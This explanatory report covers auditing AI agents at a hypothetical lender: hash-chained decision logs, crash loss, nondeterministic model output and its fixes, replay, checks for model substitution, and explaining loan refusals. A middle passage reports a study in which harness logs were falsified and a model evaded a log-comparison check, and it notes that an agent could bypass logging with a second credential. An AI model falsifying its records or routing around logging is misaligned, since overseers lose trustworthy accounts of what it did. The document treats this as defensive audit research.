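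The clients sent 155,946 requests. They received 125,112 decisions and 29,166 refusals, and got no answer to the other 1,668. The checker found every returned decision in the chain exactly once, and it found a request for every recorded decision. All 70 chains passed verification.

To test whether the checker could detect missing entries, Shaw also ran it on a system deliberately weakened with asynchronous commit, a database setting that confirms a write before the data is safely on disk. Across five runs in which the database crashed, the chain lost seven decisions that clients had already received, with at least one lost in every run. Every chain still verified, because the lost entries were the newest ones. With the normal setting, the same crash lost nothing in five runs.

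The result is convincing for this design and these faults, but the total of 125,112 decisions makes the evidence look broader than it is. Losses would cluster in the fraction of a second around a failure, and most faults occurred only five times. The tests also stopped software without cutting the power, and their results depend on the operator being honest.

### A recorded decision is not an executed action

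Because of the faults, some decisions recorded in the chain reached the client late or not at all. The chain held decisions for 287 requests that got no answer and for one that got a refusal. Another 4,548 decisions, 3.6% of those returned, arrived after the two seconds the agent's software normally waits.

By then, software in fail-closed mode has already refused the action. The lender's log could therefore contain an "allow" for a refund that the agent never paid, and an auditor who added up the allowed refunds would overstate the total paid. This error is still safer than an action with no record. In a further test with 17,810 calls made through Oathpost's client software, Shaw found no fail-closed call that ran without a recorded "allow". In fail-open mode, however, 65 calls left both a decision and a marker that they had run without one. Anyone who counted the two kinds of record separately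 would count those calls twice.

Problems can also arise after the agent has acted. If it sends a refund and the connection drops before the payment system confirms it, retrying may pay the applicant twice, while assuming the refund succeeded may hide a failed payment. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) studied this by comparing the records of the agent's software with a separate record kept at the target system. The study ran 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux, with ten kinds of fault.

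When Xu removed the software's durable record of each action, the target carried out all 170 actions, but the software never recorded any of them as finished. With all the safeguards on, this never happened. One safeguard, reconciliation, checks the target after a crash to see whether the action took place. Without it, all 100 actions known to have happened just before a crash remained ambiguous, though none happened twice.

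So the lender should treat an "allow" as proof of permission only. To show that it paid a refund, it needs the payment system's own record and an identifier in both records to match them.

### The price of waiting

In Shaw's tests, one customer organisation could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions per second with 99% of answers arriving within half a second. Across five repetitions, the rate ranged from 19.4 to 63.9. The tests ran on one laptop that was also in ordinary use, so the results are a poor guide to what a proper server could do.

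Each new fingerprint depends on the last one, so the system has to lock the chain while it adds an entry, which limits throughput. It held the lock for about 13 milliseconds, of which only about 2.5 were spent writing to disk. The rest went on exchanging messages with the database and preparing the entry. Asynchronous commit, the setting that lost evidence, therefore raised throughput on this machine only to 59.6 decisions per second, a gain well within measurement noise.

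Each organisation has its own chain, so the limit applies to each separately. Four organisations together completed about three times as many decisions as one. The distance between the decision point and its database matters more. Shaw estimates that adding 3 milliseconds to every message between them would roughly halve the decision rate.

Even the laptop would be fast enough for the lender. If each of its 1,000 daily cases needed 20 decisions, the load would average less than one decision per second over an eight-hour day. The more serious problem is that a fail-closed agent can't issue refunds while the database is down.

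Busier systems have a stronger reason to write records in batches, but it matters whether the caller waits for the batch. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured both options in one prototype. Buffered writing, where the software answers before the record is safely on disk, handled 27,193 requests per second with a median delay of 0.14 milliseconds. Waiting for a separate disk write for every record cut that to about 242 requests per second and raised the delay to 16 milliseconds. The prototype sends a signed receipt with each answer, stating whether the record was already safely on disk.

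*Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes a compromise called group commit, in which the record still comes first but many callers wait together for one disk write. The log accepted 83,765 events per second from 64 simultaneous writers and 195,393 from 256. These figures may be too high, since the tests ran on a virtual disk that can confirm a write before making it.

| Design | When the caller gets its answer | Measured rate | What a crash can lose |
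|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw | After its own record is on disk | 58.5 decisions per second | No answered decision, in the faults tested |
| Beshane, synchronised | After its own record is on disk | About 242 requests per second | No answered request, if the disk works as promised |
| Beshane, buffered | Before the record is safely on disk | 27,193 requests per second | The newest records |
| Arslan | After a shared write | 83,765 events per second, 64 writers | No answered write, if the disk works as promised |

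The rates come from different machines and cover different operations. Shaw timed whole decisions, including evaluating the rules, while Arslan timed only additions to the log. The fairest comparison is between the two versions of Beshane's prototype. The version that waited for each record was about 112 times slower.

Even a durable record can be lost if the lender switches to a backup machine that lacks the latest entries. In a drill, Arslan killed the main process and switched to its copy. One confirmed write in 40 was gone, but the log still passed verification. Shaw cites a case in production, where the operators of a company's gateway to several language models reported that their first asynchronous audit queue had silently lost data.

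Building the Merkle tree, by contrast, can safely wait until after the answer. Beshane's prototype took 97 milliseconds to combine and sign a batch of 100,000 records. Delaying this step leaves recent records open to suppression for longer, but doesn't make them more likely to be lost in a crash.

### A log that the agent's software does not write

In the cases so far, the recorder's entries were truthful and only the equipment failed. An agent's log usually comes from its harness, the software that passes messages between the language model and its tools. But if the harness omits an event or records one that never happened, a hash chain will preserve the false version.

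Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Hearsay*. They added a hash chain to the records kept by aider, a harness for coding agents, then modified aider to write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out something the model had produced, and in another 14 it added something the model had not. Aider's own chain verified in all 28 runs, as expected, because the records were already false when the chain sealed them.

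The researchers also had a separate process keep a second log outside the harness. A harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings to do anything, so this log recorded each model request and reply, each program started and each file changed. A mechanical check then compared the two logs. Anything only in the outside log was an omission, and anything only in the harness's log was a fabrication or an alteration. The check flagged all 28 runs.

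That test was easy, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge, because they knew in advance what was false. In a later test, closer to a real audit, they fixed the rules for the comparison before collecting any records, ran three harnesses with another company's model, and altered copies of 66 of the 84 records. The comparison caught 64 of the 66 and wrongly flagged none of the 84 originals. Careful reading was a poor substitute for the comparison. In a separate test on 115 altered records, the AI reader that best told altered records from clean ones noticed only about half of the changes.

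The outside log also exposed an existing fault in SWE-agent, a widely used harness that the researchers had not modified. SWE-agent accepts one tool request at a time. When the model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Records from 19 of its 28 runs in that later test had gaps from this or one similar cause, though each record looked complete. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

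A second log also has weaknesses. When the researchers gave a model the comparison rules and asked it to add undetectable falsehoods, it repeated genuine sentences from elsewhere in the record, and all 35 such attempts passed the original check. A stricter version caught every attempt in the next round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness. An operator who controls both logs can falsify both, and the best protection against that is a copy held by someone else. For the 84 later runs, the company that supplied the model had stored all 708 model calls, and its copies matched the outside log exactly.

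The lender's payment processor already records refunds and its mail server already records letters, so the lender could compare the agent's log with both every night. A refund that appears only in the processor's records probably means the agent's log has a gap, while one that appears only in the agent's log may never have been paid. The lender would still need an outside log of the model's traffic to check what the agent read and wrote in between. This would roughly double storage, because the outside log has to be about as large as the records it checks.

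### Actions that never reach a recording point

Both kinds of safeguard depend on the action passing through a point that records it. Shaw assumes that every call goes through the decision point. If an engineer gives the lender's agent a second password for the payment system, and the agent uses it to issue a refund directly, the decision point receives no request and its chain stays valid. The payment processor's log would show the refund, but only because the processor also records actions.

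*Agent Authenticator* uses a signed heartbeat, a message that the recorder sends at regular intervals, so that nobody can switch the recorder off without leaving a visible gap. The gap shows when recording stopped, but not what the agent did while the recorder was off.

The practical defence is to leave the agent no route that bypasses logging. In the later runs of Dai and colleagues, the harness could reach the network only through the logging software, and no outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. Racioppi proposes a similar restriction on the tools, which would accept connections only from the recording service. The lender could do this for refunds by giving the payment password to that service and not to the agent.

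That works for systems the lender controls. If a credit officer pastes an applicant's payslip into a personal chatbot account on a phone and acts on the answer, the lender's logs will have no record of it and no gap to show that a record is missing.

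## Repeatability: getting the same answer twice, and proving it

A complete, unaltered log shows what a system did once, but not whether it would do the same again. The lender needs to know this because rerunning the scoring model with the applicant's correct income is useful only if the model still returns the recorded risk of 31% for the incorrect income.

### Four meanings of the word

"Repeatability" covers four properties, and good evidence for one of them can be useless for the others.

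| Property | Example at the lender | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Identical output | The agent writes the same letter, character for character | Matching fingerprints of outputs from many runs, under light and heavy load |
| Same decision | The wording changes, but the refusal and the stated factors do not | Repeated runs, and a written rule for which differences count |
| Consistent performance | The agent finds the right income in a scan, a photo and a reworded request | A test set of variants with known answers, each run several times |
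| Rebuildable past state | In November the lender can run the system as it stood on 7 March | An archive of every part, and recorded cases that still give the recorded results |

An agent that produces identical output for the same input also makes the same decision, but it can still decide differently when the request is reworded, because that is a different input. A lender that has archived every part of its system can rebuild it and still get two different letters from two runs. For most complaints, only the decision has to match, since the applicant cares about the refusal and not the letter's exact wording. But the rule for which differences count has to be set before the test, or the lender could call any difference harmless afterwards.

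The scoring model should meet even the strictest standard fairly easily if it is a small program that does the same arithmetic in the same order every time. Getting repeatable output from the language model under the agent is much harder.

### Why the output changes at temperature zero

A language model scores every token in its vocabulary, and the software uses those scores to pick the next token. At temperatures above zero, it picks at random, favouring tokens with high scores. At zero, it always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should produce the same text. It often doesn't, and *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why.

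The trouble starts with rounding. Computers store fractional numbers to a limited number of digits, about 16 in one common format. Writing 1e20 for a 1 followed by 20 zeros, a computer gets

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the first line, the exact value of 0.1 + 1e20 needs 22 digits, so the computer drops the 0.1 and stores 1e20. Subtracting 1e20 then gives 0. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel before the 0.1 is added, so the result is 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

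The order of addition depends on how busy the server is. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch to use its graphics processor (GPU) efficiently. Each request involves sums with thousands of terms. When the batch is large, each GPU core can compute whole sums by itself. When the batch is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split one sum between several cores and then add the partial totals. Suppose the terms are 0.1, 1e20, −1e20 and 0.1. One core that adds them in order gets 0.1. Two cores that take two terms each get 1e20 and −1e20, which add up to 0. The exact answer is 0.2. The terms in a real model are far less extreme, and the differences are usually tiny.

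Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same result every time. This is evidence against the popular explanation that answers vary because GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order. The server would also return the same answers if it received exactly the same requests from all its users, but the lender controls only its own requests.

Most of these small differences don't change the text. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez et al., 2026) measured token probabilities in four models under different batches. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied significantly from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 varied much less. The most likely token therefore stays the same when its probability is 0.99, but it can change when two tokens are nearly tied at around 0.45.

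One swapped token can change everything after it, because the model scores each token based on the output so far. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again under load. Outputs commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, most had almost no matching stretch left. In a letter, a mismatch may only change the phrasing, but if the agent is choosing between "gross" and "net", it changes the loan application.

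### The fix and its price

Thinking Machines Lab tested how common the problem is by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero. It got 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they diverged: 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

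The lab then replaced the kernels, the small GPU programs that do the model's arithmetic, with batch-invariant ones, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 completions were then identical.

The lab timed the fix on a much smaller model, Qwen-3-8B. A run of 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 with a first deterministic version. Improving one kernel cut that to 42 seconds, 62% longer than standard. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reported an average slowdown of 34.35% for a deterministic mode in SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models. The workloads differed, so the two percentages are only roughly comparable. SGLang also accepts a seed with each request, which fixes the random draws so that a model can repeat its output even above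 temperature zero. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

Gond and colleagues object that one user's need for determinism slows down everyone in the batch. In their test, a batch of 11 requests ran at 931 tokens per second when none needed repeatable output. When one did, SGLang ran the whole batch on slower kernels, and the rate fell to about 415. Their own system, LLM-42, generates text the fast way, then rechecks only the requests that need repeatable output, in blocks of a fixed size so that the order of addition can't vary. If a token fails the check, the system replaces it, discards what followed and continues from there. With LLM-42, the same 11 requests ran at 911 tokens per second. Even when every request needed repeatable output, it recomputed at most 11% of tokens in any workload tested. They argue that evaluations, safety audits and regression tests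 need bit-identical output, but that most traffic doesn't.

That is a good argument about traffic in general, but it creates a problem for anyone who collects evidence. A deterministic rerun is only sure to match the original if the original was deterministic too, so the lender can't wait for a complaint before switching the mode on. When making each model call, it would have to flag any that might matter later, such as the one that enters an income, but it could leave routine reminders unflagged.

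Repeatability also slows systems down less than it used to. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) keeps many of the fast kernels and fixes the choice between them before the server starts. On two models spread over four GPUs, this took 4% to 17% more time per token than the standard settings, while the deterministic modes built into SGLang and its rival vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as the standard settings. Other designs leave the kernels unchanged and control the batch. *CoRun* (2026) reports that one batch-invariant multiplication took up to 36.2 times as long as the standard version, so it pads batches to fixed shapes instead. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the batch size and shape for a protected request.

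Xin and colleagues also measured how often the standard settings change the final answer, not just its wording. When they varied only the load on the server, SGLang's answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school-level maths problems, or 2.5%. At a similar rate, the outcome of about 25 of the lender's 1,000 daily cases would depend on how busy the server was. The rate may differ for reading payslips, so the lender would have to measure its own.

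### A setting called "deterministic"

Turning on a deterministic mode does not prove that the output repeats. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests the modes in vLLM and SGLang, each with two versions of the attention kernel. It varies the batch, how the server splits a long prompt, and whether the server reuses stored work from earlier requests. It also compares scores computed while the model writes a text with scores computed while the model reads the same text back.

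On Llama3.1-8B, three of the four set-ups matched in every comparison. The fourth matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between writing and reading. On Gemma3-4B, all four had mismatches in every category. The test was strict because it compared the raw scores bit by bit. A tiny difference in a score often leaves the text unchanged, and Qin and colleagues say that a mismatch is not necessarily a bug. Their own engine, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models and has a machine-checked proof, but it is slower than the standard modes.

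A guarantee for one model and kernel may therefore fail for another combination. A lender that relies on such a mode should test its own combination, for example by running 50 recorded cases at night and again at the busiest hour, then comparing the fingerprints of the outputs. It should repeat the test after every software update.

### What a replay needs

Replay means running a recorded input again through the recorded version of a system to see whether the output recurs. Xin and colleagues write the output of a language model as

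y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

where x is the prompt, s the random seed, M the model's code and weights, D the deployment (the serving software, the type of GPU and how the model is spread over several of them), T the settings that their method fixes in advance, and B the state of the batch. Batch invariance removes B from the list. Everything else has to be the same in the replay as in the original run, so a lender that retuned T for speed would need to log the old values.

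An agent adds more. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, trace the variation in agents to several layers, including the context that the software assembles for the model, the code that turns the model's text into actions, and the tools and data outside. For the lender's agent, the list of things to keep looks roughly like this:

| Part | What to keep | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
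| Weights | The model file, or the vendor's dated version name | The replay tests a different model |
| Prompt | All messages as sent, including hidden instructions | A change in template 18 looks like a change in the model |
| Retrieved data | The payslip and the income guide themselves | The agent reads today's guide |
| Tools | Definitions, versions and every result returned | The payslip reader may return other figures |
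| Sampling settings | Temperature, cut-offs and seed | The random draws differ |
| Software | Versions of the serving program, parser and retry rules | The same text may lead to another action |
| Hardware | Type and number of GPUs | Rounding may differ |
| Date and time | The clock reading the agent used | "Within the last three months" covers other months |

The log entry for the refusal recorded versions and fingerprints, which can identify the right payslip but not restore it, so the lender also has to store the file to replay the decision. Hardware will be the first thing the lender can't match, since it may no longer own the same GPUs in 2030. Thinking Machines Lab notes that another GPU or software version may return different values, so after a few years the lender may only be able to reproduce the decision, not the exact values behind it.

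With the scoring model, the replay for the applicant takes two runs. The lender first enters the recorded values, including the income of €2,150, into version 4.2.1. If the result is again 31%, the lender has evidence that it restored the right system, and it can do the second run, changing only the income, to €2,900. A result of, say, 22% would be below the 25% limit, which would show that the wrong income changed the recommendation. If the first run gives 29%, something in the rebuilt system differs, and the lender can't rely on a second run until it finds out what.

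The stored weights are enough to rerun a model but don't show how it was trained. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) attributes a trained model's behaviour jointly to the training code, the data, the settings, the random numbers drawn, the software, the hardware and the resulting weights. It proposes a strict standard under which anyone starting from the declared inputs can rebuild the model bit for bit. An auditor would need something like this standard to confirm that the supplier really trained the scoring model without, for instance, applicants' nationality. Retraining a small scoring model is feasible, but the cost alone usually rules out retraining a large language model.

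### Agents in a changing world

An agent can't be fully replayed if it acts on things that change. Hydari and Iqbal describe an agent as a loop in which the model writes text, the software turns the text into an action, the outside world returns a result, and the result becomes part of the next input. The result depends on both the action and the state of the world at that moment. Fixing the random seed therefore doesn't guarantee the same result, because a database row may have changed or a payment service may time out.

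Recorded results solve part of this problem. In a replay, the lender can give the agent the payslip reader's original output, and must replace the payment system with a stand-in so that the replay doesn't issue a second refund. But the recording covers only the calls the agent made the first time. If the agent originally asked the applicant for a payslip but asks for a bank statement in the replay, no recorded reply fits, and the tester would have to invent one.

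The lender can still replay the agent one step at a time. For each model call, it restores the recorded context, lets the model respond, and compares the response with the record. It then moves on to the next recorded context, regardless of what the model wrote. This shows at which step the behaviour differs, but not where a different choice would have led. To find that out, the lender needs a test copy of its systems and many runs. Hydari and Iqbal recommend measuring success rates and the variance between runs where variation is expected. The number of runs has to be fairly large, because an agent that fails 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of completing 100 independent runs without a failure.

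### When the vendor changes or retires the model

If the lender calls a vendor's model over the internet, it doesn't control the weights or the kernels. Hydari and Iqbal point out that vendors who offer a seed may promise only best-effort repeatability, because the systems behind the service can change. Hatta adds that a vendor can change the model or withdraw the service.

The lender can first protect itself by requesting a dated version of the model instead of a general name. It can also keep a fixed set of perhaps 200 past cases with checked answers and run them every week, so that a silent change shows up in the results. The contract should require notice before the provider withdraws a version. During the notice period, the lender can run the same cases through the old and new models, examine every changed decision and save the old model's answers, since nobody can reproduce them later.

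The lender could use a model with downloadable weights for decisions that it may have to replay for years. Storing the weights is fairly easy, since a model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 60 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Running the model requires GPUs and staff, which is a bigger commitment for a mid-sized lender.

Once a vendor has retired a model, the lender can no longer replay the model's decisions and has to rely on the record alone. The record is often enough, as it was for finding the income error, but a replay would have helped to explain why the agent chose the net figure.

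### Is it the model on the invoice?

A vendor or reseller may also serve a cheaper model than the one it advertises. The lender can verify a model it runs itself by checking a fingerprint or signature on the file, but a remote service returns only text, so there is no file to check. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier audit by Gao and colleagues, in which a third of the services offering Llama models deviated from the reference weights.

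Even an honest server can give different answers to the same prompt, so most tests compare patterns over many answers instead of checking one answer against a trusted copy's. *One Token Is Enough* uses single-token answers. For example, when asked for a random number, language models pick some numbers more often than others, and those numbers differ between models, so the spread of answers helps to identify the model. *KBF* (2026) checks resellers with questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, which the genuine model answers stably and a cheaper one may get wrong, and compares the answers with those from the vendor's official service. An audit costs about $0.67 even for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so a lender could afford one every day. But this comparison can't detect a change the vendor makes to the official service itself. For that, the lender would need answers saved from before the change.

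A failed test does not prove fraud. *API-TAIL* (2026) stresses that honest providers choose their own temperature, cut-offs and hidden instructions, usually without documenting them, and that these settings also change the answers. It also considers providers who substitute a model for only some requests. If 5% of requests go to the substitute, 20 test prompts have a 64% chance of reaching it at least once, and 100 prompts have a 99% chance. The test must still recognise the few answers that came from the substitute.

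Stronger evidence requires access that few vendors give customers. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) lists methods that use the model's internal states, the provider's logs or trusted execution environments. These environments are protected areas of a processor that can attest to the software they run. Without such a record from March, a test in November can identify only the model served in November.

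### Consistency across repeats and variants

Pinning every version doesn't help with inputs the system has never seen, and real applicants rarely phrase things the way the test set does. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models hold up when a question changes slightly. The Google researchers wrote 544 prompts that people find easy, grouped in families of four, and ran 18 models on them. In one prompt, the models see a picture of coffee mugs and have to count the ones in front that have no steam rising from them.

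The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes a stricter score, which credits a model for a family of four prompt variants only if it answers all four correctly across repeated attempts. On that score, the same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Yet they solved every family when one success in several attempts was enough, so they had the ability but applied it inconsistently.

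Part of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The prompts are also unusually hard, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a prompt that at least one of five models had got wrong. The 85.8% is therefore a poor estimate of reliability on everyday work, but it shows how much inconsistency a single-try score can miss. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, which is a concern for an agent that reads photographed payslips.

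The lender could build its own small test from, say, 50 payslips. It would prepare four versions of each (a scan, a phone photo, a different column order and a reworded request), run each version four times, and count the payslips that the agent reads correctly in all 16 runs. AI Verify's repeatability check only tests whether repeated runs stay within the owner's limits, so it would miss an agent that always reads scans correctly and always misreads photos.

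### Repeatable errors

A system can pass every test for identical output and still be wrong each time. Qin and colleagues say that their definition of determinism is not a definition of correctness. If the lender pinned every part of its agent, the replay would put the wrong figure, €2,150, in the gross income field again, and the fingerprint would match. The agent would probably make the same mistake for other applicants whose payslips have the same layout.

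Some variation can be useful. Suppose that, at a temperature above zero, the agent reads one payslip ten times and enters the gross figure seven times and the net figure three times. The disagreement is a reason to send the case to a credit officer. With a fixed seed, or in deterministic mode at temperature zero, all ten runs would give the same figure, possibly the net one, and the officer would have to look at the payslip to notice the error.

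## Explainability: producing reasons and testing whether they are true

A replay can confirm that the scoring model would refuse the same application again, but it doesn't show why. The applicant needs a short reason she can check against her own documents and dispute. The credit officer needs to understand how the model behaves in general, for example that it gives low scores to people who have just changed jobs, so he knows when to overrule it. An auditor needs evidence that the reasons in the refusal letters match what the model computed.

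One explanation rarely serves every audience. A list of 40 weighted inputs may satisfy the auditor but baffle the applicant. A letter saying "Your income is too low" is clear to the applicant, but the auditor can't tell from it whether income really drove the score. The auditor is looking for faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the output, and even a clear, convincing letter can lack it.

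### What the law asks a lender to explain

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Under the wording reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, people who consider that such a decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. If a lender uses a model it bought to decide on loans, the lender must provide the explanation, not the company that sold the model. This applies even if a credit officer signs off on the decision, because the decision only has to be based on the system's output.

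The wording does not specify the method or the level of detail. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. On that reading, a letter that only mentions that a model was used would not be enough.

The starting date is also unclear. Under the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions. But the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, so it is doubtful whether an applicant can rely on Article 86 before then.

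The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, judged that the balance had shifted towards such a right, and the EU Court of Justice confirmed the right on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

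In that case, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it, but an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

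The lender might argue that its refusals are not solely automated, since an officer confirms each one. An earlier ruling by the same court, on the German credit agency SCHUFA in 2023, weakens that argument. Under that ruling, producing a score is itself an automated decision when the lender draws strongly on the score. A log showing that the officer spent 40 seconds on the review and did not open the payslip would also count against the lender.

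American law is more specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a creditor that refuses a loan generally has 30 days from the completed application to send an adverse action notice. The notice must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Saying that the applicant did not reach the required score is not enough. The official commentary requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the creditor actually considered or scored, and it states that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. An auditor can test this duty more easily than the European ones by comparing the notice with the model.

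### Dividing a score among its inputs

To find the principal reasons, the lender can use feature attribution, which divides a model's output among its inputs and gives each a share of the credit. The best-known method uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains of a group among its members. SHAP is a popular tool that applies them to models. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that feature becomes known, taken over every order in which the features could become known. For feature i,

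φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Most models can't run with inputs missing, so the software usually fills the gaps with values from a reference group of other applicants and averages the resulting scores.

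Suppose a lender uses a simplified model that scores applicants from 0 to 1 based only on income and debt, with higher scores better. An applicant scores 0.20 and the lender refuses her.

| Known features | Score, compared with all applicants | Score, compared with approved applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Income only | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Debt only | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.20 | 0.20 |

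The first comparison is with all applicants. Learning income before debt lowers the score from 0.50 to 0.40, and learning it after debt lowers the score from 0.35 to 0.20. Income's share is the average of these two changes, −0.10 and −0.15, which is −0.125. Debt's share, calculated the same way, is the average of −0.15 and −0.20, which is −0.175. The shares add up to −0.30, the whole gap between 0.50 and 0.20. Debt has the larger share, so it is the main reason for the refusal in this comparison.

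When the applicant is compared with approved applicants, income's share is the average of −0.35 and −0.40, or −0.375. Debt's share is the average of −0.20 and −0.25, or −0.225. Income is now the main reason, although the applicant, the model and the score are the same.

Both answers are valid, because debt most sets her apart from applicants in general, while income most sets her apart from people who got a loan. The commentary on Regulation B similarly lets a creditor compare each factor with the average among all applicants or among those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Two lenders could therefore send the same person different principal reasons and both comply. A lender could also pick the group that produces the reasons it is more comfortable giving, so an auditor should ask who chose the group and when.

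Computing the values exactly means testing every set S, and 20 features give about a million sets, so general-purpose software tests only a sample. Pathak (2026) notes in *TRACE* that a variant called TreeSHAP computes exact values efficiently for models built from decision trees, a common type in credit scoring. Filling gaps from other people's data can also create implausible applicants, such as someone with an income of €1,500 a month and loan payments of €4,000, and the model's scores for them still enter the average.

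### What would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. For an applicant x whose default risk f(x) is above the lender's limit of 25%, the software looks for the x′ that minimises

d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≤ 25%

where d measures how far apart the two applications are. The applicant whose income the agent entered as €2,150 might read: "With a gross monthly income of €2,650, the model would have recommended approval." Her payslip says €2,900, so she would spot the error at once without knowing anything about the model. This is also very close to what the Court of Justice suggested.

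Paying off a loan might also have brought her below the limit, and whether that counts as a smaller change than earning more depends on how the lender's distance measure weighs a euro of income against a euro of debt. The search has to exclude changes that people can't make, such as becoming younger. The lender also has to avoid promising approval, because the model may have changed by the time an applicant returns with a higher income. As Pathak points out, counterfactuals are designed to leave out the model's underlying logic, so they suit applicants better than auditors.

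The lender could avoid many of these problems with a model simple enough to read directly. A traditional scorecard adds up points for bands of income, debt and payment history, so the calculation is the explanation. Rudin (2019) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* that complex models often perform no better than simple ones on structured data with meaningful features. Loan applications are such data, so a lender that chooses an opaque model should be able to show how much accuracy it gained. Even a scorecard doesn't show which factor was the main reason for a decision, though, because a score of twelve points for income is low only in comparison with another applicant's.

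### Disagreement and impossibility

Attribution methods often give different explanations for the same decision. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) compared six methods by checking, for example, how many top features two methods shared and whether they ranked those features in the same order. The methods often disagreed, and the data scientists in the study had no principled way to choose between them.

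LIME can produce a different explanation for the same application on each run, because it makes random changes to the application and fits a simple model to the resulting scores. Pathak argues that a reason for refusing a loan is not defensible if it depends on a random seed, and that seems right.

Some disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. But *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proved that, for reasonably flexible kinds of model, a large family of methods, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at some basic questions, such as whether a small rise in a feature would raise the score.

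Two models can give an input the same Shapley value but respond differently when that input changes. Suppose income is a model's only input, and an applicant scores 0.20 against a reference group average of 0.50. Income's Shapley value is then −0.30. In one version of the model, the score rises with every extra €100. In another, it stays flat until income reaches €3,000. The Shapley value is −0.30 in both, so the applicant can't tell from it whether earning €100 more would raise the score. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then testing the model on it directly. Here, the lender would run the model again with €100 added to the applicant's income.

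Letoffe, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025) later changed the function v, in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, in a way that avoids the known cases where SHAP ranks less important features above more important ones. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther and colleagues (2025) proved that many popular explanations, including counterfactuals, do not narrow down what a complex model might be doing unless the reader already knows that the model belongs to a restricted class. The applicant's counterfactual would still be correct for her, but an auditor could conclude little from it about anyone else.

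### Do explanations improve decisions?

User studies of explanations have had mixed results. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two alone, and providing explanations made no significant difference.

Explanations seem to make people more willing to follow advice. Hur and colleagues (2025) asked 63 doctors to decide on blood for surgical patients with a system's help. The doctors moved closer to the system's recommendation when it came with a SHAP chart, and closer still when a written clinical explanation was added. For a lender, greater acceptance is good only if the recommendations are right. A more useful test would be to put known errors into loan officers' cases, such as net income entered in the gross income field, and count how many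 the officers catch with and without the explanation.

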